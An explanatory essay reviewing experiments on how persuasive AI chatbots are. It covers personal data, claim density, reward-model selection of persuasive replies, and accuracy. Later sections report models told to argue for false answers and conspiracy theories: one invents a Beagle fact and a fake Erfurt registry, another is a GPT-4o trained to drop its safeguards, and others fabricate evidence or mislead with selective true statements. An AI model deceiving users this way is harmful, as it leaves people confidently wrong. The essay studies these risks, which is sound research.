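The comparison favours the model in one respect, because the researchers told it to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, which an earlier experiment had found to work. So some of its lead may reflect the researchers' knowledge of how to raise money in a text chat rather than the model's own ability. The sums were also tiny, and participants had only just received the money.

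All the human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends and doctors may have more influence on someone who already trusts them. If the woman with the tax question heard about the September deadline from her accountant, we couldn't tell from the model's lead over debaters and canvassers whether the model or the accountant would persuade her.

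### Giving the model personal information

A common fear about persuasive AI is that a model could use what it knows about someone to tailor its arguments to them. The best-known evidence comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They independently varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4 and whether the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They also chose topics on which opinions were weak, moderate or strong, which made 12 combinations with 50 debates in each.

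Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, and the researchers then randomly assigned them a side to argue. Each debate had a four-minute opening, a three-minute rebuttal and a three-minute conclusion. Participants then rated their agreement again, and counted as persuaded if their rating had moved towards their opponent's side. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage and, if it had the personal data, to use it "astutely" to craft convincing arguments.

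The main result is that people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2 percent higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without that access. A change in odds can seem larger than the same change expressed as a percentage of people. Suppose 30 out of 100 people agree with the opponent after debating a human. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44 people out of 100, or 14 more.

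Salvi and colleagues also report the result as a win rate. When one person who debated GPT-4 with personal data is paired with one who debated a human, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4 percent of pairs, excluding ties. This can be calculated from the odds as 1.812 / (1 + 1.812), and the table applies the same formula to the other comparisons and their intervals.

| Comparison | Difference in odds (95% interval) | Win rate (95% interval) |
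|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data, against human without | +81.2% (26.0 to 160.7) | 64% (56 to 72) |
| GPT-4 without data, against human without | +21.9% (−16.2 to 77.3) | 55% (46 to 64) |
| Human with data, against human without | −15.7% (−42.2 to 23.0) | 46% (37 to 55) |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% (−2.9 to 127.6) | 60% (49 to 69) |

The last row compares GPT-4 with and without personal data, and its interval includes the possibility of no difference. The original article gave this comparison a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold for significance, and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (2026), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, reports that the p-value was a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, and they now say that they cannot conclusively establish any added benefit from this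 comparison alone. People who read the article between May 2025 and September 2026 saw a stronger claim than the data supported.

The experiment doesn't show that the data is useless either. A 48.7 percent gain in the odds would be substantial if it were real, but each of the two figures comes from about 150 debates, so the experiment could only have detected a large effect. We also can't conclude much from the fact that humans didn't benefit from the data, because they had only a few minutes to read it and work out how to use it while also debating.

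The debate format makes these numbers hard to compare with those from other experiments. Participants spent ten minutes arguing for their assigned side, which may have helped convince them of it. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to end the debate more attached to the side they had argued for. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from preventing people from persuading themselves.

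### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Three other experiments from 2024 tested single messages rather than debates, and their results seem to disagree. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 to write iPhone ads for people with particular personalities, such as "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" or someone reserved and quiet. Participants compared the ads and later filled in a personality questionnaire. More extraverted people tended to prefer the ad for extraverts, and the same was true of openness and conscientiousness, but not of agreeableness. A larger repeat with 471 people found the same pattern, with smaller effects. Telling people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities made no detectable difference.

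Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran a similar test on political ads from Facebook. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite each ad in two versions, one for people who like new experiences and one for people who prefer what they know. About 800 British participants rated ads from each model. Participants found an ad slightly more persuasive the better it fitted their personality, though the effect was statistically significant only for ChatGPT's versions and fell just short for GPT-3's. The researchers estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000.

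Telling people about such targeting may not protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on ads tailored to personality, and the ads kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their website inserted participants' answers about their demographics and politics into GPT-4's instructions, and GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words on the spot. Messages tailored to the person reading them moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points on average, while messages written without any personal information moved it by 6.2 points. The difference was not significant, but it gives no sign that tailoring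 helped. Using up to nine facts about a person worked no better than using one.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different baselines. Matz and colleagues compared an ad for extraverts with one for introverts, and Simchon and colleagues compared ads that fitted a person well with ads that fitted badly. A tailored ad can persuade someone more than a badly matched ad does without persuading them more than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this directly by also giving some people messages tailored to false information about them. Those messages moved opinion by 3.1 pp, significantly less than the generic ones. The effect of correctly tailored messages fell in between and was not statistically distinguishable from either.

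A mismatch therefore seems to do more harm than a match does good. This makes sense if most people respond to much the same arguments. GPT-4 may also have relied on stereotypes, as Hackenburg and Margetts suggest. For example, a message based on a stereotype of older Democrats could put many of them off.

The experiments also measured different things. Matz and colleagues' participants chose between ads, and Simchon and colleagues' participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed. Only Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's views on the issue after they read the message. Simchon and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.41 between perceived and actual persuasion, so some ads that people find convincing will not change their views.

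Teeny and Matz objected that the null result does not prove that tailoring fails. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected later experiments to find some benefit from tailoring.

### A small effect, measured precisely

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* did find a very small benefit from personalization in its British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest put the participant's first rating, and their written reasons for it, into the model's instructions. In the second, the researchers trained models on earlier conversations that included these reasons and nine demographic and political facts about each person. In the third, they also gave all this information to a separate model that picked among draft replies.

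On average, personalization increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No personalization method added more than 1 pp in any study. The effect is probably real, since the interval excludes zero, but it is small compared with an average persuasive effect of 9.4 pp. Switching between two versions of GPT-4o made eight times as much difference.

This result is compatible with Salvi and colleagues' because their interval is so wide. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to an increase of about 3 percent in the odds, which falls within their interval of −2.9 to +127.6 percent. Their central estimate of 48.7 percent would correspond to 5 or 6 points, more than ten times the British figure. The conversion is rough, because the tasks and scales differ, but it suggests that the two results differ mainly on effects that the smaller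 experiment could not measure well. Small experiments that report striking results also tend to overestimate them, since modest estimates attract less notice.

The kind of personal data can't easily explain the difference. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six demographic facts and expected richer information to make it more persuasive. The models tested in Britain had richer information, including each person's own explanation of their view, but it increased the models' persuasiveness less.

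The baseline may matter more, because the British models without personal data could still answer whatever objections came up in the conversation. Giving them the person's reasons in advance supplied information that would soon have come up anyway. The figure of 0.43 pp therefore measures the benefit of having information about a person beforehand, not the benefit of responding to that person. Answering people's own evidence for a conspiracy theory may have made Costello and colleagues' model much more persuasive, even if a profile would have added little.

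The length of the replies may also matter. With only one or two sentences per stage, Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 had to be selective about its arguments, and personal information may have helped it select them. Their analysis gives this slight support, since GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the data, which led them to suspect that it raised different issues. A model that can write 300 words at a time has less need to be selective, because it can include every argument and leave the reader to respond to whichever one appeals. But length can't fully explain the difference, since Hackenburg and Margetts also used short messages and found no benefit from tailoring.

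On this evidence, the claim that personal data makes models especially persuasive is weak. Models can persuade people very well without it, and in the most precise measurement it increased their effect by about a twentieth. There are good privacy reasons to keep demographic data from a chatbot, but doing so would do little to limit its influence.

The claim could still be true of chatbots that remember earlier conversations. None of these personalization experiments gave a model a long history with a user. Such a history could include which explanations the person accepted, whom they trust and what they worry about. In a factual dispute, it could make a mistake more specific. A model that remembers the woman is self-employed could tell her, falsely, that the September deadline applies only to people with an employer. She might find that reason harder to dismiss than the six general ones because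 it appears to take her situation into account. The same memory could also help the model find the date that does apply to her.

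## Why the arguments persuade, and what happens to their accuracy

The models lost their lead over debaters when they had to write as slowly and briefly as people do. The leading explanation is that long, fast replies contain more claims that a reader could check, such as figures, dates and research findings. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of these claims in a conversation its claim density. If this is right, a model defending the October deadline persuades mainly by giving six reasons instead of one.

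In the British studies, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions, or prompts, for each conversation. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The information prompt, which told it to present plenty of facts and evidence, worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for the basic prompt, while moral appeals and deep canvassing moved them less than the basic prompt did.

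The researchers then used GPT-4o to pick out the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated closely with the model's (r = 0.87). The information prompt produced the most claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

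Random assignment shows that the information prompt made the models more persuasive, but not that the extra claims were the reason. Prompting for facts may also change a reply's tone, its structure or how directly it answers the participant. The 0.30 pp figure describes a correlation between the effects of different prompts, so we can't assume that adding one claim to a reply would make it 0.30 pp more persuasive.

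### A closer test, and some awkward results

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with debaters and canvassers come closer to testing the effect of the claims themselves. The limits on length and speed cut the models' output from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants rated the constrained models about 12 points lower than the unconstrained ones for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants felt they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and feeling understood. This is what we would expect if the limits mainly removed information, although the delay before each reply may also have contributed.

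Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). This too is a correlation, but the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words was, so the result doesn't just reflect longer conversations.

The researchers fitted this relationship on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 matters as much as going from 20 to 40. If the whole 4.2-point drop came from the missing claims, each doubling would be worth about

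4.2 / log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 2.6 points.

If every claim added 0.30 percentage points, having 25 fewer claims would have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points. The actual drop was much smaller, so the 0.30 figure probably overstates how much extra claims add in conversations that already contain many. For the woman with the tax question, the second reason for October would matter more than the sixth.

The coached debaters fit the account less well. After coaching, they made about 1.6 (54 percent) more claims per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained models made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the constrained models in their analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models that made the same number of claims. This difference may be due to chance, since the interval runs from −0.1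 to 3.0, but the debaters may also have chosen their few claims better.

Chen and colleagues provide stronger counter-evidence from two experiments on newer models. They used the information prompt from the British studies word for word and found that, overall, it worked no better than a plain instruction to persuade. In August 2025, the information prompt moved support on the immigration question by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for the plain prompt. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. The information prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-4.1's effect was 12.7 points with the information prompt and 17.1 with the plain one, and GPT-5's was 11.0 and 20.4.

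The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers did not produce larger changes of opinion. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, was most strongly associated with persuasion, though a chatbot may be more likely to suggest one to someone who already seems convinced.

These results may be compatible with the claim-density account. Newer models write at length without being asked to, and if their ordinary replies already contain dozens of claims, a request for more evidence may add little. Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a conversation used sources and numbers, not how many claims it contained. Still, their results show that telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues also question an experiment in which Lin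 and colleagues found that election chatbots were less persuasive when barred from using facts. A model restricted this way may argue worse in general, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the facts.

We also don't know why more claims would persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The difference matters to someone trying to resist a mistaken model. If one of the six reasons for October convinces the taxpayer, she can look it up, but if the length of the list convinces her, disproving one reason may not help much.

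### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The 1.6 pp gain from a tenfold increase in computing power is a pooled estimate for two kinds of model. The gain was 1.8 pp among open models of different sizes that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same training in ordinary conversation. It was 0.3 pp, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

The second model that picked among draft replies in the British studies is called a reward model. To build it, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how much the conversation would change the participant's mind. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved.

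During a new conversation, the reward model scored 12 drafts of each reply, or 20 in the last study, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. In the tax example, one draft might say that the rules may have changed and suggest checking the tax office's website, while another gives six reasons for October. If the reward model predicts that the second will persuade the user more, she never sees the first. The score depends only on predicted persuasion, so accuracy helps a draft only if it also makes the draft more persuasive.

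This selection made two open Llama models 2.3 pp more persuasive, from a starting point of 7.3 pp. Commercial models gained only 0.6 pp on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no detectable gain.

Replies chosen by the reward model contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, those would explain about 0.35 pp of the 2.3 pp gain. The reward model must therefore also have been selecting for something else, possibly claims more relevant to what the participant had just said.

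### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score every claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted claims above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. The scores correlated strongly with those of the two fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

Models were less accurate when instructed to use information. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The table gives the results for the other changes.

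| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Share of claims rated accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to the Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Most persuasive combination instead of the average condition | +6.5 | −14.0 |

The most persuasive combination produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across the studies. A participant therefore read nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five. A more persuasive conversation could leave people with more accurate information as well as more misinformation.

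Among the open models with identical training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so greater persuasiveness did not always mean lower accuracy. Accuracy fell with particular methods, but the size of the drop is uncertain. A model that has to produce 25 facts will probably use more obscure ones, and an automated checker may give a true but obscure claim a low score because it finds little online about the claim. The fact-checkers' sample can't settle this, because it came only from the older GPT-4o, which made fewer claims. All these models date from May 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

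### Whether falsehood itself persuades

The most persuasive settings also produced the most inaccurate claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the inaccuracy itself increased persuasion. They told one Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect was 0.7 percentage points lower than with the standard information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. This test is weak because the instruction barely changed how much the model made up. But when the researchers compared all their conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

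The errors are more likely a by-product of pressure to produce many claims. A model may run out of facts it can reproduce accurately and continue with ones it reproduces poorly.

The 2026 results support the same conclusion. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, with an R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89. This difference doesn't show that inaccurate claims are especially persuasive, because leaving them out would weaken the prediction even if both kinds worked equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with persuasion.

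Lin and colleagues also checked the claims in their election experiments. Most were accurate, but in the United States, Canada and Poland, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai note that the pattern held across language models, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful. They suggest that what the models "know" is uneven. If so, a model told to be truthful would still repeat errors it had learned as facts, like the old deadline in the tax example.

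These results don't show that falsehood is more persuasive either. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate claims, but it moved likely Harris voters less than the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters. The two groups may have differed in how persuadable they were, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

False claims can do a lot of harm without being unusually persuasive if people don't notice they are false. In the 2026 experiments, participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Participants were also as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

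People may still be able to recognise errors in other settings. These conversations were about public policy, the claims came quickly, and few participants could have known whether a particular statistic was right. The taxpayer has a better chance, because she has already read about the September deadline and knows that the model contradicts it. But if the model supports its answer with the claim that amendments of this kind take effect a year later, she may well accept that, because nothing she has read suggests otherwise.

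### Confident wording

A rival explanation is that models persuade by sounding sure. Liu and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wording with that of the human persuaders in their quiz. They counted "maximizers", which express the highest degree of something ("completely", "totally"), "boosters", which are strong but less absolute ("deeply"), and hedges ("maybe", "probably").

They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of Claude's 7.6-point lead in compliance was explained by its heavier use of maximizers. Claude's maximizer density was 0.15 higher than people's on the researchers' scale, and compliance rose 10.4 percentage points with each unit of density. Multiplying the two gives about 1.5 points, roughly a fifth of the lead. Boosters and hedges explained none of the lead.

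Only the first of these numbers comes from a randomized comparison. Nobody randomly varied how many maximizers a quiz taker read, and a persuader may be more inclined to write "absolutely" to someone who is already agreeing. Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may be a proxy for features of the text they did not measure. DeepSeek v3, the other model they tested, used even more maximizers than Claude but did not significantly outperform people overall.

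Their analysis is also consistent with the claim-density account. They estimated that Claude's greater word count accounted for 6.5 points of its lead, over four times as much as its maximizers did. With all the language measures in one model, the estimate for word count fell to 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. Only maximizers accounted for a statistically significant share of the lead, which reflects how precisely their contribution could be measured rather than how large it was. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14, so the two groups overlapped too little to estimate length's contribution precisely.

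Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 2026 experiments and did not find it. Their models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' advantage.

Both findings may be right, since the models and tasks were so different. In a policy debate, a persuader has almost unlimited material to cite. A two-choice quiz question may have only a few relevant facts, particularly when the persuader has to defend the wrong answer, so an emphatic tone could matter more. A dispute about a filing deadline has a single right answer, like a quiz question, but the model has statutes, forms and amendments to cite.

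The claim-density account still has better support, because limiting the models' output at random also made them less persuasive, whereas these studies include no comparable test of confident wording. But counting words is a crude way to measure confidence. "The deadline is 31 October" sounds completely sure, even though it contains no maximizer or booster. Leaving out "probably" may have a larger effect than adding "totally". This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that conversations changed opinions less when the chatbot acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs, although that finding is also only a correlation.

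## Experiments in which a model argues for a false claim

In the debater experiments, people could hardly tell which partners were giving them inaccurate claims. A model may therefore be able to persuade people of a false conclusion about as easily as a true one. Three research teams have tested this by having models defend claims the researchers knew to be false. Because the models were told to argue for these claims, the results apply only partly to honest mistakes.

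### A quiz with money at stake

Liu and colleagues ran the main version of their quiz in February 2025 with 1,242 Americans. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took the quiz: 180 alone, 354 with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Everyone received £5, with £10 bonuses for the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans.

Some questions were ordinary trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" had no written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher in two weeks. For each question, the quiz taker and the persuader had up to three minutes, and each sent at least two messages.

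Except on the forecasts, the researchers gave the persuader the correct answer and said whether to argue for or against it. They told Claude that lying was fine and that, if asked, it should pretend it was always steering its partner towards the right answer. In one conversation, Claude had to convince someone that Darwin did not sail on the Beagle. It wrote that his ship was HMS Endeavour, that the Beagle belonged to Captain Cook, and that it remembered studying this in a history of science class. In another, it argued that Luther was the German reformer's first name. When the quiz taker asked which documents showed this, Claude cited a monastery registry in Erfurt that supposedly listed him as "Brother Luther". Like the six reasons for the October deadline, these details sound easy to check, but a quiz taker with a three-minute limit and no web access can't do so.

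The table gives the share of questions that quiz takers answered correctly. It includes a follow-up experiment with 559 people and another model, DeepSeek v3, in which questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts.

| Experiment | Persuader | Accuracy when persuader argues for the right answer | Accuracy when persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
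| Main | Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Main | None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Follow-up | DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 57.8% |
| Follow-up | None | 75.3% | 75.3% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had a smaller effect in both cases, raising accuracy by 7.8 points and lowering it by the same amount.

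False arguments had more room to change accuracy than true ones, because people working alone already got 70 percent right, which left 30 points to gain and 70 to lose. The larger loss (15.1 points, against a gain of 12.2) therefore doesn't show that false arguments work better. Claude's true arguments eliminated about 41 percent of the wrong answers (12.2 out of 29.8), while its false arguments eliminated about 22 percent of the right ones (15.1 out of 70.2). When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90 percent of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, the gain from true arguments rose to 15.3 points and the loss from false ones fell to 10.9. On these harder questions, true arguments had some advantage, perhaps because the right answer fitted things people half remembered.

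The false arguments still did a lot of damage, and the quiz takers probably didn't feel misled. Those who talked to Claude rated their confidence in their answers at 78.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 66.5 for people working alone. Yet they got about 69 percent right, slightly fewer than people working alone, when we count both the questions on which Claude argued for the right answer and those on which it argued for the wrong one. Talking to Claude made people more confident without making them more accurate overall, and people who feel sure have less reason to check a fact such as a filing deadline.

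### How the effect wore off

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than compliance with humans, and it then fell by about one point per question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. Compliance did not clearly decline when Claude argued for the right answer. Compliance with DeepSeek fell similarly, while compliance with human persuaders held steady.

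One explanation is that some people caught the model defending a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues looked for cases where a quiz taker remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer despite the persuader's arguments against it. After such a case, compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent with Claude and from 67.0 to 57.4 percent with DeepSeek. With human persuaders it barely changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 percent.

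Catching the model misleading them probably did make people more sceptical of it, although this analysis is exploratory. People who catch a model probably know more than those who don't, which would also make them harder to mislead on later questions. But the same should be true of people who catch a human, and their later compliance hardly changed.

Repetition may also have contributed to the decline. The researchers used a newer version of Claude to count repeated phrases and arguments, which averaged 5.3 per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for humans. About 91 percent of Claude's partners correctly guessed they were talking to an AI, but that belief alone doesn't seem to explain it. Around half of the people with a human persuader also thought their partner was an AI, and they did not become more resistant as the quiz went on.

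Growing scepticism would protect users of an ordinary chatbot much less. About half of the arguments in the quiz were for wrong answers, so people had several chances in half an hour to notice something they knew to be false. Users of an assistant that is usually right get far fewer chances, and they mostly ask about things they don't already know. The taxpayer could catch the error about the deadline because she has read about the change, but someone who just asked for the date could not.

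### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Quiz takers could lose only a small bonus, and few of them probably cared about trivia such as who sailed on which ship. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs that people take more seriously. The team included all three researchers behind the earlier experiments in which a model argued against conspiracy theories. Those experiments recruited believers, who could not become much more convinced. The new ones recruited people who were unsure about a theory, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue against the theory (debunking) or for it (bunking).

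The four experiments involved 3,996 Americans in total. In three of them, the researchers explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence for either side. An automated check classified 91 percent of the participants' theories as false and only 2 percent as true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers' collaborators had trained to ignore nearly all of its safeguards. Arguing for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against one ("debunking") lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o, tested next, had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. When asked to argue for the conspiracy theory, it did so in 97 percent of conversations, so OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. One participant's rating of the claim that the government sprays chemicals from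 planes to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied several pieces of made-up evidence.

These experiments had no control group, so the figures are before-and-after changes. That probably doesn't matter much, because participants started near the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean should be small.

The averages don't show that debunking produced large changes in belief more often than bunking did. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7 percent in the bunking group. Bunking more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking more often persuaded them to drop it. If people act differently only after a large change in belief, a true argument may therefore do more good than a false one does harm, even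 if the average changes are equal.

Participants also seemed to like the model that misled them. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model, and said it gave them more new information and was less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. This may be partly because people had chosen theories they found somewhat plausible, so the bunking model reinforced a suspicion they already had. The woman with the tax question would be in a different position because the model contradicts her.

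Costello and colleagues are inconsistent about these ratings. They pool the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, across all four experiments, and write that the debunking model was rated 0.23 standard deviations higher, which contradicts their abstract and discussion. They may have swapped the two groups in that sentence, or the debunking model may have been rated higher in the later experiments. The bunking model consistently received higher ratings in the first two experiments, but those ratings apply only to GPT-4o.

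### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew standard GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The increase in belief from bunking fell to 4.6 points (interval 2.5 to 6.6), while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points.

The model's claims also became much more accurate. An AI fact-checker again scored each claim from 0 to 100, and here the researchers counted scores below 40 as false.

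| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The constraint seems to have reduced bunking in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model did argue for the theory but was only about 64 percent as persuasive as before, which implies an effect of roughly 0.64 × 11.9, or 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

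0.85 × 7.6 + 0.15 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.3 points,

which is close to the 4.6 points that the researchers measured. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to follow the instruction to bunk. But weaker arguments alone would have reduced the effect from 11.9 to about 7.6 points, which is more than half of the total drop.

This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the researchers recruited separate participants for each experiment. Those in the truth-constraint experiment were about ten years younger on average than those who talked to the unconstrained models. The researchers also did not preregister the truth-constraint experiment. Still, debunking had about the same effect in both experiments, so the new participants were probably not much harder to persuade in general.

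### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the truth constraint, bunking raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A model arguing that NASA faked the moon landings could point out that NASA no longer has its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union, and that the astronauts rehearsed on an artificial lunar surface. Together, these facts suggest a hoax if the model leaves out that copies of the broadcast survive and that geologists in many countries have studied the rocks the astronauts brought back.

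Some direct evidence suggests that bunking doesn't need many false claims. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 11.5 points with standard GPT-4o and by 5.1 points with the truth constraint, about as much as in bunking conversations overall. This comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because it may be easier to argue accurately for a theory that has more truth in it. But it suggests that checking a model's claims one at a time would miss much of the problem.

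### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models had their normal safeguards, but the researchers again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when each model was told to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Claims rated false |
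|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

When debunking, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Most of these effects are clearly larger than GPT-4o's in either direction. That fits the claim-density account, since the newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as standard GPT-4o.

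Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini and still raised belief the most. Three models are too few to show a trend, but the result agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier finding that inaccuracy in itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive.

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 percent, so people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. A capable model can therefore resist an instruction to mislead people, though three of the four did not. It is unclear how far this resistance extends, because a model may learn to refuse requests to promote well-known conspiracy theories but still defend a wrong quiz answer.

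Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade. Regular chatbot users may therefore not be especially easy to persuade, even if they trust the technology. Using AI often may increase people's trust in it but also give them more practice at noticing its errors.

### What an explanation adds to a bare verdict

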